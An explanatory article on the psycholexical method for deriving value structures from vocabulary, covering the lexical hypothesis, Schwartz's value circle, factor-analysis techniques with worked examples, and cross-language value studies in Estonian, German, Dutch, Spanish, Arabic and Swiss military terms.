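# Deriving value systems from language: the psycholexical approach in humans and in language models

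## What is the psycholexical approach, and how does a list of words become a value structure?

The psycholexical approach is a method for finding the basic dimensions on which people differ. Psychologists collect the words a language has for some subject, ask people to rate those words, and examine which ratings rise and fall together. Personality researchers developed the method during the twentieth century and used it to identify the Big Five, the best-known set of personality traits. Psychologists have applied it to values since 2002. Since 2024, two projects, ValueLex and the Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach (GPLA), have applied it to large language models. The aim is to learn what these systems treat as important without using a list of values that psychologists made for people.

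In psychology, a value is something a person treats as important across situations and uses to guide choices. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, defines values as "desirable transsituational goals, varying in importance", which serve as guiding principles in the life of a person or a group. Security and independence fit this definition, but thirst and a liking for blue ties do not.

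A value system is a set of values together with the relations among them: which go together and which conflict. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes a value hierarchy, which is how important each value is to a given individual, from a value structure, which is how the values relate to one another. The psycholexical approach is used to find the structure. Two people can have the same structure but opposite hierarchies. For example, one may put wealth first and kindness last while the other does the reverse, and the two values conflict for both of them.

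### The lexical hypothesis

The psycholexical approach rests on the lexical hypothesis, the claim that whatever matters to the speakers of a language ends up in its vocabulary. Goldberg explained how this happens for personality in *Language and Personality*, a research plan from the 1970s. The more a difference between people matters in their daily dealings, the more they notice it and want to talk about it, until eventually they invent a word for it. Goldberg quotes an earlier psychologist, Raymond Cattell, who saw that this vocabulary is limited to what people do to one another. Cattell remarked that if chairs, automobiles and cheeses had tongues, there would be trait words for light and heavy sitters. A dictionary therefore reflects the standpoint of its speakers, and the hypothesis doesn't imply that it will cover matters they have no reason to discuss.

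Galton began the counting of words in 1884. In *Measurement of Character*, he sampled pages from the index of Roget's Thesaurus and estimated that the book held "fully one thousand words expressive of character". He wrote that each word had its own shade of meaning but shared a large part of its meaning with some of the others. Later statistical methods address the problem of this overlap. Galton concluded from it that, since nobody could define an aspect of character, one should define a test and record what people do.

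In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected every term in Webster's unabridged dictionary that could distinguish one person's behaviour from another's, which included "mincing" but not "walking". They sorted the resulting 17,953 terms into four columns. The first, for stable traits such as "aggressive" and "sociable", held 4,504. Cattell then cut the material to 171 terms, largely because he lacked the resources to collect and analyse more data. Goldberg reports in *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits*, a history of the field, that Cattell claimed at least a dozen factors (dimensions that each summarise a group of correlated words), but other researchers who analysed his variables could replicate only five.

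Warren Norman suspected that Cattell's short list had hidden other factors. In the 1960s he returned to the dictionary, extended the Allport and Odbert list to 18,125 terms and cut it to about 2,800 stable traits. He never tested his suspicion, but Goldberg and others did, and the larger lists again gave five factors: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect. Saucier (2009), in *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies*, credits Norman in 1963 and Goldberg in 1981 with proposing to test the Big Five on natural language. Goldberg proposed analysing many languages separately, each with its own words, and looking for factors that recur across them. The results have been mixed. Saucier and Goldberg (2001), in *Lexical Studies of Indigenous Personality Factors*, compared English with twelve other languages and concluded that some reproduce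 the Big Five better than others.

Trait researchers mostly left value words alone. In *Crucial Semantic and Linguistic Aspects of Personality*, Saucier (2007) lists twelve categories of words whose place in personality research is disputed, one of which is attitudes, values and beliefs. A narrow selection of words excludes all twelve. The people who did study values had trouble justifying their lists. Milton Rokeach, whose 1973 survey of 36 values dominated the field for years, gathered them from the literature, interviews in Michigan and trait words, and did not claim the list was complete. Schwartz points out that one could study an almost infinite number of specific values.

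The argument for starting from a dictionary comes from the trait studies. Saucier and Goldberg observe that a researcher can write endlessly many questionnaire sentences, but a language has only so many single words, so one can argue that a selection of words represents the whole. They hold that people are described mainly with adjectives ("helpful"), whereas many value words are nouns ("freedom", "wealth"). This difference probably matters little. Schwartz cites a study in which 166 Israeli teachers rated 89 values, sixteen of them in both noun and adjective form, and the importance ratings and correlations were virtually the same for the two forms.

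### Schwartz's theory-driven alternative

Schwartz's account of human values, the most influential one, started from theory rather than from words. He argued that every society must meet individuals' biological needs, coordinate people with one another, and ensure that groups survive. In his account, values are these requirements turned into goals that people can talk about. He derived ten basic values from this reasoning before turning to data. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) later divided the same range of values into nineteen.

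| Higher-order value | Basic value | Goal | Values in the 2012 refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Stimulation |
| Shared between openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure | Hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Achievement |
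| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, control over people and resources | Dominance; resources; face (keeping one's public image) |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Personal; societal |
| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others or break norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion | Tradition; humility |
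| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

The ten values are considered a system, rather than just a list, because pursuing one is thought to help or hinder pursuing others. Pursuing personal success is likely to get in the way of helping others, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. Benevolence and conformity are compatible because both call for behaviour that one's close group approves of. The ten values form a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. Two oppositions summarise the circle: openness to change versus conservation, and self-enhancement versus self-transcendence.

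The circle is continuous, like a colour wheel, and the borders between values are drawn for convenience, so nineteen values can replace ten without contradicting them. Schwartz and colleagues divided the circle more finely for practical reasons. In earlier data, for example, only the "thought" half of self-direction explained why self-direction correlates with the personality trait of openness. Two of the nineteen values lie on borders: face between power and security, and humility between conservation and self-transcendence.

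To test the original theory, Schwartz used a survey of 56 values. He had chosen 52 to represent the ten types and four to represent a possible eleventh, spirituality. Between 1988 and 1993, people in 97 samples from 44 countries (25,863 people in total) rated each value as a guiding principle in their lives, on a scale from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). For each sample, Schwartz drew a map on which values with similar patterns of correlation lie close together, and checked whether the ten types formed separate regions in the right order. Openness opposed conservation in 96 samples, and self-enhancement opposed self-transcendence in 94. But all ten types formed separate regions in only 29% of samples, though the types that mixed were usually neighbours, and just ten samples matched the predicted order exactly. Spirituality formed a region in 42% of samples, and Schwartz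 dropped it as unreliable across cultures.

This is strong evidence for the two oppositions but weaker evidence that the ten values are all there are, since Schwartz chose nearly all the survey's words to represent those ten. He recognized this problem and invited local researchers to add values they thought were missing. They added values in 19 samples, and almost all of these fell in the region the theory predicted. The exception was a group of four citizenship values, which formed a separate region among Polish teachers but not among Polish students. Schwartz called the evidence suggestive but "no definitive proof". Advocates of the psycholexical approach think a dictionary is a better safeguard against omissions, and their disagreement with Schwartz is largely about this.

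### From a dictionary to factors

Both approaches correlate ratings, but they differ in where the words come from and how far the correlations determine the value structure. A psycholexical study begins with someone reading through a dictionary and listing every term that might name a value. The test for inclusion has to be explicit, for instance whether the word could name a guiding principle in somebody's life.

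Judges then prune the list. In Norman's trait study, the team removed about 60% of the 18,125 terms because they were purely evaluative ("nice"), physical ("hairy"), vague or obscure. The team removed this many even though one member of staff had to propose each exclusion, at least two of three others had to agree, and doubtful words stayed in. They later removed several hundred more stable-trait terms. The remaining 2,800 went, in lists of 200, to groups of 100 students, whose tasks included defining each word or crossing it out if they did not know it. In a value study, the words that survive such pruning form the value lexicon.

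Each respondent, or subject, then rates how important each word is as a guiding principle, which produces a table with one row per subject and one column per word. For every pair of words, the researcher computes a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how far the two sets of ratings move together. A lexicon of 100 words yields 4,950 correlations, too many to read a structure from directly, so the researcher has to condense them.

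A factor does the condensing: it is a single dimension that stands in for a group of correlated words. Researchers extract factors with one of two related techniques. Principal components analysis summarises all the variation in the ratings, and factor analysis only the part that words share. The word "factor" serves for the results of both. Three quantities describe them:

- The loading of a word on a factor is the correlation between the two. A word with a loading of 0.9 is close to a pure expression of the factor, and a word with a loading near zero has nothing to do with it.
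- The eigenvalue of a factor says how much variation it accounts for, with one word as the unit. The eigenvalues of all possible factors add up to the number of words.
- In principal components analysis, the eigenvalue equals the sum of the squared loadings on the factor before rotation.

There are as many possible factors as words, so the researcher has to decide how many to keep. One rule is to keep those with eigenvalues above 1, on the reasoning that a factor should account for more variance than a single word does. Another is the scree test, in which the researcher plots the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and keeps the factors that come before the curve flattens. The two rules can give different numbers of factors.

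The factors are then rotated. The correlations determine the space that the chosen factors span, but the axes can point in any direction within it, and each direction gives different loadings. Varimax rotation turns the axes so that, as far as possible, each word loads highly on one factor and close to zero on the rest. It does this by maximising the variance of the squared loadings within each factor. The axes stay at right angles, so the factors are uncorrelated with each other. This is a drawback for studying values. Schwartz complained that earlier researchers who derived value types from data treated their factors as independent, and so had no account of which values conflict. A study that uses varimax has to recover the relations between values in some other way, for example from words with negative loadings. Oblique rotation, which both Cattell and Louis Thurstone (a pioneer of factor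 analysis) preferred, lets the factors correlate.

Finally someone looks at the words with the highest loadings and gives the factor a name. Two further statistics help to judge the result. Cronbach's alpha says how consistently a set of words measures one thing. With k words and an average correlation r between them, its standardised form is

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

A broad value tends to have a low alpha, because covering all of its aspects requires words that correlate only weakly. Schwartz and colleagues give this as the reason some of the original ten values had low reliabilities. Tradition, whose items mixed custom with humility, had the lowest.

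The congruence coefficient compares factors from two studies that share the same words. If x and y are the loadings of each word in the first and second study, the coefficient is

φ = Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²).

It reaches 1 when the two patterns of loadings are proportional. Psychologists commonly take a value of about 0.95 or higher as a sign that the two factors are the same.

### Four words, two factors or one

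Suppose a sample of people has rated the four value words kindness, helpfulness, wealth and success. Kindness and helpfulness correlate at 0.6, and so do wealth and success. Each word in one pair correlates at 0.1 with each word in the other.

This table is so regular that one row is enough to find the eigenvalues. If all four words have the same sign, the row for kindness adds up to 1 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.8. If wealth and success have a minus sign, it adds up to 1 + 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.4. The last two patterns contrast kindness with helpfulness and wealth with success, and each gives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The four eigenvalues are therefore 1.8, 1.4, 0.4 and 0.4, which sum to four, as they must. Two exceed 1, the scree plot drops off after the second, and together these two factors account for 80% of the variation.

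| Word | Factor 1, unrotated | Factor 2, unrotated | Factor 1, varimax | Factor 2, varimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Helpfulness | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Wealth | 0.67 | −0.59 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| Success | 0.67 | −0.59 | 0.06 | 0.89 |

The unrotated and rotated loadings fit the correlations equally well but give the factors different meanings. Before rotation, one factor is how much people value everything, and the other is whether they lean towards kindness or towards success. After rotation, one factor is how much people care about others, and the other, almost independent of the first, is how much they care about getting on in the world. Researchers prefer the rotated factors because they are easier to name.

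Now let some raters call everything important while others are sparing with high marks. A person's general generosity with the scale pushes all the ratings up or down together, so words that have little to do with each other begin to correlate. Say the correlations between the pairs rise from 0.1 to 0.4 and those within the pairs stay at 0.6. The eigenvalues become 2.4, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4. Only one exceeds 1. A researcher who follows that rule keeps a single factor on which all four words load 0.77, and reports that people have one value, something like "importance". (In real data the correlations within the pairs would rise too. If the habit alone brings the others up to 0.4, they reach about 0.73 and the eigenvalues are 2.53, 0.93, 0.27 and 0.27, so the rule still keeps one factor.)

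The two groups are still present in the data. If the researcher keeps two factors anyway and rotates them, the loadings are 0.86 and 0.23, and the congruence coefficient between the kindness factor in the two data sets is 0.98. The single factor has a congruence of only 0.75 with it. The scree plot doesn't help much, because the curve drops steeply after the first eigenvalue and again, less steeply, after the second. Cronbach's alpha is misleading. Kindness and helpfulness on their own have an alpha of 0.75. All four words together have an alpha of 0.59 in the original data and 0.78 in the inflated data, so the four-word scale now looks more reliable than the two-word scale, even though it mixes the two groups.

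In trait research, the structure found depends on how many factors researchers extract. Saucier and Goldberg report that when only one is extracted, the favourable ends of all the word clusters line up on it, and the factor amounts to general approval. With three, the factors resemble extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness, and further factors split off as more are kept. Each solution is a valid description at a different level of detail, so a researcher who reports "the" number of values has chosen one of those levels.

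### What centring does

Researchers usually correct for uneven use of the scale by centring, which means subtracting each respondent's average rating from each of their ratings so that only relative priorities remain. Ratings of 7, 7, 5 and 5 for the four words become 1, 1, −1 and −1, as do ratings of 4, 4, 2 and 2. Saucier and Goldberg describe a stronger version from the trait studies, which also gives every respondent's ratings the same spread.

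Centring exactly cancels a rater's general generosity, but it also changes the correlations between the words. In the first data set, the correlations within the pairs fall from 0.6 to 0.27, and those between the pairs fall from 0.1 to −0.64. Only one factor still has an eigenvalue above 1 (2.55), with kindness and helpfulness at one end and wealth and success at the other. The same four words have now produced two nearly independent values, one undifferentiated value, and one opposition between two values.

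Part of this opposition comes from centring each person's ratings so that they sum to zero, because a higher rating for one word then requires lower ratings for others. Among n centred words of equal variance, the correlations average −1/(n − 1), which is −0.33 for four words and about −0.02 for 56. Because the average is always negative, any positive correlations must be balanced by negative ones elsewhere. An opposition in centred ratings therefore shows that people put one value above another in relative terms, but not that people who care more about wealth care less about kindness in absolute terms.

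The part that centring removes may not be noise, since some people may really care more about everything. Schwartz dealt with differences in scale use earlier, while collecting the ratings. His respondents read through each list first and rated their most and least important values before the others, which anchored their use of the scale. Rokeach had divided his values into two lists, end states and ways of behaving, and earlier maps seemed to confirm the division. Schwartz thought these maps probably showed only that people had used the scale differently for the two lists, and with anchoring the division disappeared.

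### Which words go in

The choice of words can decide whether a value appears as a factor. If we drop "wealth" from the first example and leave the other correlations alone, the eigenvalues of the remaining three words are 1.63, 0.97 and 0.4. The rule of keeping eigenvalues above 1 now leaves only the kindness factor, on which success loads a weak 0.28. Nobody's attitude to success has changed, but the list no longer has another word that correlates strongly with it. If we instead add "generosity" to the original four words, with correlations of 0.6 with kindness and helpfulness and 0.1 with success and wealth, the leading eigenvalues are 2.29 and 1.51. The caring factor now explains much more of the variance than the success factor.

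Saucier and Goldberg would not regard this as a flaw, because one of their premises is that a dense cluster of near-synonyms is a sign that an attribute matters to the speakers of a language, so it should produce a strong factor. But this argument holds only if the word list keeps the clusters at their natural size. Judges who cut near-duplicates to shorten a questionnaire remove the evidence that the premise relies on.

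The Big Five shows how leaving words out can affect what researchers call a factor. Its fifth factor was called "Culture" for years. Goldberg traces the label to an accident in which Cattell replaced his variables for intellect with an intelligence test and later dropped the test too. With almost no intellect words in the data, researchers named the factor after the words that remained. When Goldberg and others put intellect words back, "Intellect" turned out to be the better name.

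John Digman believed for years that child personality had at least ten factors. In 1978, while preparing to teach a course, he reanalysed the correlations from several classic studies. The factors matched strikingly well across studies when he rotated five, but not when he rotated six or more, and he gave up the idea that there were at least ten. Unlike an eigenvalue rule, this comparison tests whether a factor recurs when other people supply the ratings. Saucier and Goldberg make recurrence a premise of the whole psycholexical approach, holding that the dimensions that matter most are those that recur across samples, analytic procedures and languages. By that standard, a value factor found in a single language counts for little until studies of speakers of other languages find it too.

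## What value structures did the human studies find, and do they agree across languages?

Aavik and Allik first applied the psycholexical approach to values in 2002, using Estonian vocabulary. Eggimann Zanetti, Ruch and Annen (2023), in *The utility of the psycholexical approach for identifying military core values*, list three studies that followed: Renner's on Austrian German in 2003, De Raad and Van Oudenhoven's on Dutch in 2008, and Morales-Vives and colleagues' on Spanish in 2012. Creţu and colleagues studied Romanian, also in 2012. Outside Europe, Renner, Peltzer and Phaswana studied Northern Sotho, a South African language, and Renner and Myambo, in *The Arabic Language and Contemporary Egyptian National Values*, studied Arabic in Egypt. Eggimann Zanetti and colleagues drew up a value list for a single profession, the Swiss military.

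These researchers asked people much the same thing, namely how far each value guides them. The answers gave between four and eight factors.

| Vocabulary | Words rated | Raters | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian | 78 | 294 | Benevolence; self-enhancement; broadmindedness; hedonism; conservatism; self-realization |
| Austrian German | 383 nouns and 299 adjectives | 456 | Nouns: balance; intellectualism; conservatism; salvation; profit. Adjectives: the same without conservatism |
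| Dutch | 641 | 634 | Eight, among them benevolence; love and happiness; organization and achievement; competence; status and comfort; family and tradition; spirituality |
| Spanish | 566 | 532 | Social recognition; competence; love and happiness; benevolence; equilibrium; family; idealism |
| Egyptian Arabic | 327 nouns | 773 | Nobility and compassion; discipline; advancement; self-actualization; belief and commitment; counter-culture |
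| Swiss military | 25 | 550 | Freedom; social cohesion; good soldiership; mutual respect; military conformity |

Most of the national lists in the table have a factor for kindness to others, and all four European lists have one for money or social standing. But similar factor names are weak evidence that the languages agree, because researchers choose the names after looking at the words, and they compiled the word lists in quite different ways.

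### How the researchers made their lists

The Estonian researchers found 560 value words in a dictionary of correct usage and cut them to 78 before anyone rated them. The ratings yielded six factors, which were all correlated with one another and shared a single broader dimension.

Renner kept far more words and used them to test Rokeach's division between end states and ways of behaving. Respondents rated a list of nouns for the end states and a list of adjectives for the ways of behaving. Four of the five noun factors reappeared among the adjectives, and Renner concluded that people do not distinguish between the two kinds of value. Schwartz had already reached the same conclusion about Rokeach's lists.

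The Austrian factors later became a 54-item questionnaire. Its five scales are intellectualism, harmony, religiosity, materialism and conservatism, three of which have different names from the noun factors they resemble. In *A contribution towards validating the Austrian Value Questionnaire by group comparisons* (2004), Renner used it to test predictions about groups expected to differ in their values, including 30 Catholic priests and nuns, 33 psychology students, 33 economics students and 40 prisoners. Such a comparison can show that a religiosity scale measures religiosity, but not whether Austrians have five basic values or eight, because a good religiosity scale would separate priests from economics students either way.

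The Dutch list started with 4,659 words that might describe values, which the researchers reduced to 641. Seventy of these were synonyms of values in Schwartz's survey. Participants also rated 25 words from the survey that had no direct synonym on the list, to allow a comparison, but the researchers left these out of the analysis that produced the eight factors. Some of the 634 participants rated themselves and others rated somebody else. Ratings of somebody else may differ from self-ratings, since the rater has to infer the other person's priorities from their conduct.

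For Spanish, the researchers used a computer database instead of a dictionary. It held 31,428 common words of between 3 and 12 letters, and they reduced it in five stages:

1. One researcher removed words unrelated to human behaviour or thought, such as names of physical objects, which left 9,762.
2. The same researcher removed words that clearly did not describe values, for example those with a negative connotation. This left 2,356.
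3. Three judges answered yes or no to whether each word described something people find important, preferring nouns where they sounded natural. A word went only if all three said no, and 952 stayed.
4. Eight judges rated each word from 1 to 5 for how well it described a value. The researchers dropped words whose ratings added up to less than 24, which is an average below the neutral midpoint of 3. This left 650.
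5. Two judges removed one of each pair of words that they agreed were synonyms, and 566 remained.

The later stages were careful, with inter-judge reliabilities of 0.71 and 0.81. But one person had already made more than 90% of the cuts, without the cross-checks used in Norman's trait study. Removing synonyms also thinned out the clusters of similar words that the psycholexical approach treats as a sign of importance. And because the researchers removed negative words at the second stage, respondents saw almost nothing they would want to rate as unimportant, which encourages the uniformly high ratings that inflate correlations.

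### Why the Spanish study has seven factors

The Spanish eigenvalues show that choosing the number of factors takes considerable judgement. The first is 96.1 and the second 38.9. The next three fall from 16.9 to 11.4, and the sixth to the tenth decline slowly from 8.9 to 6.3. The rule of keeping every factor with an eigenvalue above 1 does not help, because even the tenth is well above that, and the researchers thought the scree plot allowed anything from five to ten factors. They rotated every solution from two factors to ten and correlated the factors of each with those of the next. Social recognition, competence, and love and happiness stayed virtually unchanged from the four-factor solution to the seven-factor one, while other factors split. A combined factor of idealism and equilibrium in the six-factor solution shared 77% of its variance with the later equilibrium factor but only 21%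 with the later idealism factor, which was therefore mostly new.

The researchers stopped at seven factors for the Spanish solution because solutions with more factors included some that made no sense to them and did not resemble any from earlier studies. Using resemblance as a criterion is reasonable if the aim is to find factors that recur, but it means the later agreement between the Spanish and Dutch factors isn't fully independent evidence, because the researchers chose the Spanish solution partly for that agreement.

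They also divided their data at random and checked whether both halves gave the same factors. Congruence coefficients between the halves were as follows:

| Factor | Five-factor solution | Seven-factor solution |
|---|---|---|
| Social recognition | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Competence | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Love and happiness | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Benevolence | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Equilibrium | – | 0.74 |
| Family | 0.68 | 0.70 |
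| Idealism | – | 0.67 |

The six-factor solution did worse, with coefficients down to 0.48 for family. Five and seven factors were about equally stable, and the researchers chose seven because it provided additional values. However, these additional values are less stable than the rest. Social recognition and competence are almost the same in both halves of the sample of Spanish students, while idealism, family and equilibrium differ noticeably between the halves.

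The Spanish researchers saw the influence of culture in the content of the factors. Their social recognition factor contains power and fame but also beauty and elegance. Benevolence includes politeness and religion along with generosity. Idealism combines ecology, recycling and rebelliousness with nationalism, a combination they attributed to Spain's division into regions with strong identities. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and idealism was the factor that replicated worst between the two halves. The explanation would be more convincing if nationalism and recycling fell into the same factor again in a second Spanish sample.

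### Outside Europe and inside an army

Northern Sotho has no adjectives, so the list for that language consisted of 138 nouns. Principal components analysis again gave five factors.

In Egypt, local people made the choices that required knowledge of the culture. Four Egyptian raters selected 327 nouns from an Arabic dictionary, and a focus group of seven current or former students interpreted and named the six resulting factors, which explain 29.4% of the variance. Renner and Myambo think the factors reflect the traditional ethic of Arabic society and a concern with the community typical of collectivist societies. The nobility and compassion factor resembles European benevolence, at least in name. Counter-culture has no obvious European equivalent, and none of the six names refers to wealth or prestige, though the advancement factor may include some words for them. All 773 raters were students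 at the American University in Cairo, which teaches in English, so they are an unusual sample of Arabic speakers.

The Swiss military study departs furthest from the original idea because it did not take its words from a dictionary. Eggimann Zanetti and an experienced commander separately read about 350 pages of service regulations, ethics reports and training guidelines, looking for expressions that refer to desirable characteristics or conduct. They agreed on 90. Ratings by senior military leaders helped reduce these to 25, and 550 career officers and non-commissioned officers then rated how far each applied to their everyday military decisions and actions.

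Eggimann Zanetti and colleagues point out that these terms were selected in advance, since they come from documents that tell soldiers how to behave. The lexical hypothesis relies on words entering ordinary language because many speakers find them useful, but people in authority chose the words in these documents. The five factors therefore show how soldiers organise the values their employer prescribes, and cannot include any value that soldiers hold but the regulations omit. Still, drawing terms from the institution's own documents at least ties the list to that institution, which is an advantage over the ready-made items usually used in military research. Schumm and colleagues, for instance, gave American soldiers 15 such items and found four factors: dedication, integrity, bearing and job commitment. The Swiss result cannot count for or against a general structure of values, because 25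 words from one profession cover too little of the vocabulary.

### Comparing factors within one sample

The Spanish researchers tried to compare their factors with those from other countries without collecting new data. They translated the words that best represented each foreign factor and looked for equivalents among the 566 Spanish words. They found 116 equivalents for the Dutch factors, 43 for the Estonian and 47 for the Austrian. They then scored each Spanish student on both the foreign and the Spanish factors and correlated the two sets of scores.

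The Spanish social recognition factor corresponded most closely to Dutch status and comfort, Estonian self-enhancement and Austrian profit. Benevolence matched the Dutch and Estonian factors of the same name, and love and happiness matched the Dutch factor of the same name. Spanish family corresponded to Dutch family and tradition, while Spanish competence corresponded to both Dutch competence and Dutch organization and achievement. Idealism had only moderate correlations, mainly with Dutch spirituality and Austrian intellectualism. Most Spanish factors correlated with several factors from the other studies, so the researchers concluded that there was no one-to-one match.

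They also asked how well a whole set of factors could predict each factor in another set. The Spanish factors predicted all the foreign ones well, with multiple correlations from 0.76 to 0.95, but the foreign sets predicted Spanish equilibrium, family or idealism only moderately. The researchers took this to mean that the foreign systems do not cover the full range of Spanish values. List length could also explain part of the gap, because shorter lists measure less reliably and predict less. The Spanish scores drew on all 566 words, including the markers, while the Austrian system used only 47. The researchers also warn that using the same self-ratings for every system may have raised the correlations.

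Comparing how value factors relate to personality avoids some of these problems because it does not require matching individual value words across languages. The European studies agree fairly well on these relationships. More agreeable people scored lower on status-related factors in all three places where researchers checked (Dutch status and comfort, Spanish social recognition and Austrian profit). They also scored higher on benevolence in the Dutch and Spanish studies. More conscientious people put more weight on organization and achievement in the Dutch study and on competence in the Spanish one. Extraversion correlated with love and happiness in both. These patterns suggest that at least the factors for caring, status and competence refer to similar things across the languages, even if their exact boundaries differ.

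### One structure for Dutch, German and Spanish

Analyzing data from several languages together is a more direct test. De Raad and Renner did this in *German-Dutch Comparison of Factors of Psycholexically Derived Values* (2011). They had ratings of 641 Dutch and 496 German value words, and extracted solutions with one to eight factors in each language. They could compare the factors only on the 168 items that the two lists shared.

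Congruences were calculated first between the original factors and then after target rotation, which turns the factors of one language until they match those of the other as closely as possible. Rotation is useful because two languages may have the same underlying space with the axes pointing in different directions. But because it maximizes agreement, it also raises the coefficients somewhat when the structures are unrelated. De Raad and Renner used three procedures and arrived at a recurrent joint structure with five factors.

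De Raad and colleagues (2016) added Spanish. They translated the three lists into English and treated words with the same translation as the same item. This gave 139 words that occurred in all three languages and 413 that occurred in at least two. The matching involves judgement, and for Dutch and German alone the new count was 194 common items instead of the earlier 168. For example, the German word *Sicherheit* can mean "safety", "security" or "certainty" in English, so its match in another language depends on which translation the researchers choose.

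They then used simultaneous components analysis. An ordinary principal components analysis of each language would produce three separate sets of loadings. Simultaneous components analysis requires one set of loadings for everybody while letting individuals have their own scores. If Xₖ is the table of ratings in language k, Fₖ the scores of its respondents and B the common table of loadings, the method looks for the values that make

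Σₖ ‖Xₖ − FₖB′‖²

as small as possible, where the double bars stand for the size of the difference between the actual ratings and those that the components reproduce. B has no subscript k, and that is the whole difference from three separate analyses.

Of the 413 words in the larger set, 274 occur in only two of the three languages, so nobody in the third sample rated them. This leaves 274 of the 1,239 combinations of word and language (22%) without ratings. De Raad and colleagues filled these gaps by imputation, which means estimating the missing ratings from the existing ones. If a word has no Spanish ratings, for example, the estimate has to rely on how Dutch and German speakers rated it. Imputation lets the analysis use three times as many words, but the estimates can't show whether Spaniards would have used such a word differently.

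The analysis of the 413 words gave five factors: interpersonal relatedness, status and respect, commitment and tradition, competence, and autonomy. Status and respect repeats the theme of money and standing found in all the European studies, and commitment and tradition resembles factors in the Dutch and Austrian data. Autonomy is more surprising because neither the Austrian nor the Spanish researchers had reported a factor by that name.

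De Raad and colleagues divided the five broad factors into narrower facets using secondary loadings. Each word belongs to the factor on which it loads highest, and its second-highest loading determines its facet within that factor. For example, a word that loaded 0.50 on status and respect, 0.30 on competence, and little on the other three factors would belong to status and respect, in a facet with other status words that have a positive second loading on competence. Words with no substantial second loading go into a facet that represents the factor in its pure form. Because the second loading can be positive or negative on any of the four other factors, each factor has room for eight mixed facets and a pure one, though many may be empty in practice. One facet of a status factor, labelled "comfort", includes words such as comfort, respect, consumption, sexuality and aesthetics.

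### How much of it is common?

Simultaneous components analysis fits a single set of loadings to all the languages, so it returns common factors even if the languages don't share a structure. The main test of a shared structure is whether analysing each language separately produces similar factors.

Comparing the separate five-factor solutions across the three pairs of languages gives 15 congruence coefficients, five for each pair. Six reach 0.85, a common minimum for calling two factors fairly similar. Eight reach 0.80, the more lenient threshold De Raad and colleagues chose, so nearly half of the comparisons fail even by that standard. The coefficient is the cosine of the angle between two sets of loadings, so 0.80 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees, 0.85 to 32 degrees, and 0.95, where psychologists begin to speak of the same factor, to 18 degrees.

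Between languages, only 40% of factors reached 0.85 and 53% reached 0.80, which is poor support for five universal values. The two halves of the Spanish data give a fairer idea of how much agreement to expect. Even within that one language, only three of five factors (60%) reached 0.85, and lowering the threshold to 0.80 added none. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the Spanish halves contained less data but more words. Still, they suggest that a good part of the disagreement between languages is ordinary instability, which also appears among students at the same university. The studies are too small and the weaker factors too faint to tell that instability apart from a cultural difference.

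Another reason for doubt is that, in each of the three languages, the first factor before rotation accounts for 17 to 19% of the variance and the second for only 4 to 7%. The Spanish researchers interpreted their first factor as a general value factor, and the Estonian researchers also found one dimension common to all their factors. This general factor probably reflects both real differences in how much people care about values and a habit of giving high ratings.

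A general factor of this kind looks the same in every language almost automatically. If it explains 17% of the variance, its average squared loading is 0.17. If the loadings are also all positive, with a standard deviation of 0.12, their average is 0.39. Two languages would then have a congruence of 0.92 on this factor even if the words with the highest loadings in one were unrelated to those in the other. Rotation spreads the general factor across all five final factors, so it no longer appears separately but can still contribute to their resemblance across languages.

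The common solution explains 28% of the variance. The five largest Spanish eigenvalues add up to 31.5% of the variance in the Spanish list, so requiring three languages to share one set of loadings doesn't seem to reduce the explained variance much, though the two figures come from different sets of words. But if 17 to 19 of the 28 percentage points correspond to the general factor, only 9 to 11 are left for everything that distinguishes one value from another. The dispute about whether there are five, eight or ten values therefore concerns a small part of the variance in people's ratings.

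Results agree more across languages when researchers remove the general factor and extract fewer dimensions. The Dutch and Spanish researchers both standardised each respondent's ratings, so that everyone had the same average and spread, and then extracted two factors. In both languages, the first factor contrasted values that serve other people, like helpfulness or solidarity, with values that serve oneself, like leadership or popularity. The second factor was similar in the two languages but not identical. It contrasted order and duty with joy in the Dutch data, and competence and perseverance with love and good mood in the Spanish data. Standardising makes some opposition inevitable, as centring does, but it doesn't determine which values end up at opposite ends. The same kinds of value did so in both languages, which is the best evidence in these studies for a shared structure.

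With five factors, the choice of words still affects the result. When De Raad and colleagues analysed only the 139 words present in all three languages, four of the five common factors remained, but a factor they called virtue replaced competence. The smaller set needs no imputation, but it lost a factor that was among the most stable in the Spanish data and that shares its name with a Dutch factor. Competence probably disappeared because too many words about ability lacked an equivalent in one of the languages, leaving too few to form a separate factor. Virtue may be missing from the larger analysis because the added words drew its members towards other factors.

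The 139 words are also only 22% of the Dutch list, 28% of the German and 25% of the Spanish. The words left out lack an equivalent in at least one of the other two languages. The larger analysis adds the words that two languages share, but it still omits every word found in only one, where one would expect a culture to express its distinctive values. A joint analysis can show that people structure their shared vocabulary in similar ways, but it provides little information about the rest. This limit is awkward because psychologists recommended the approach partly for deriving values from each language's own vocabulary.

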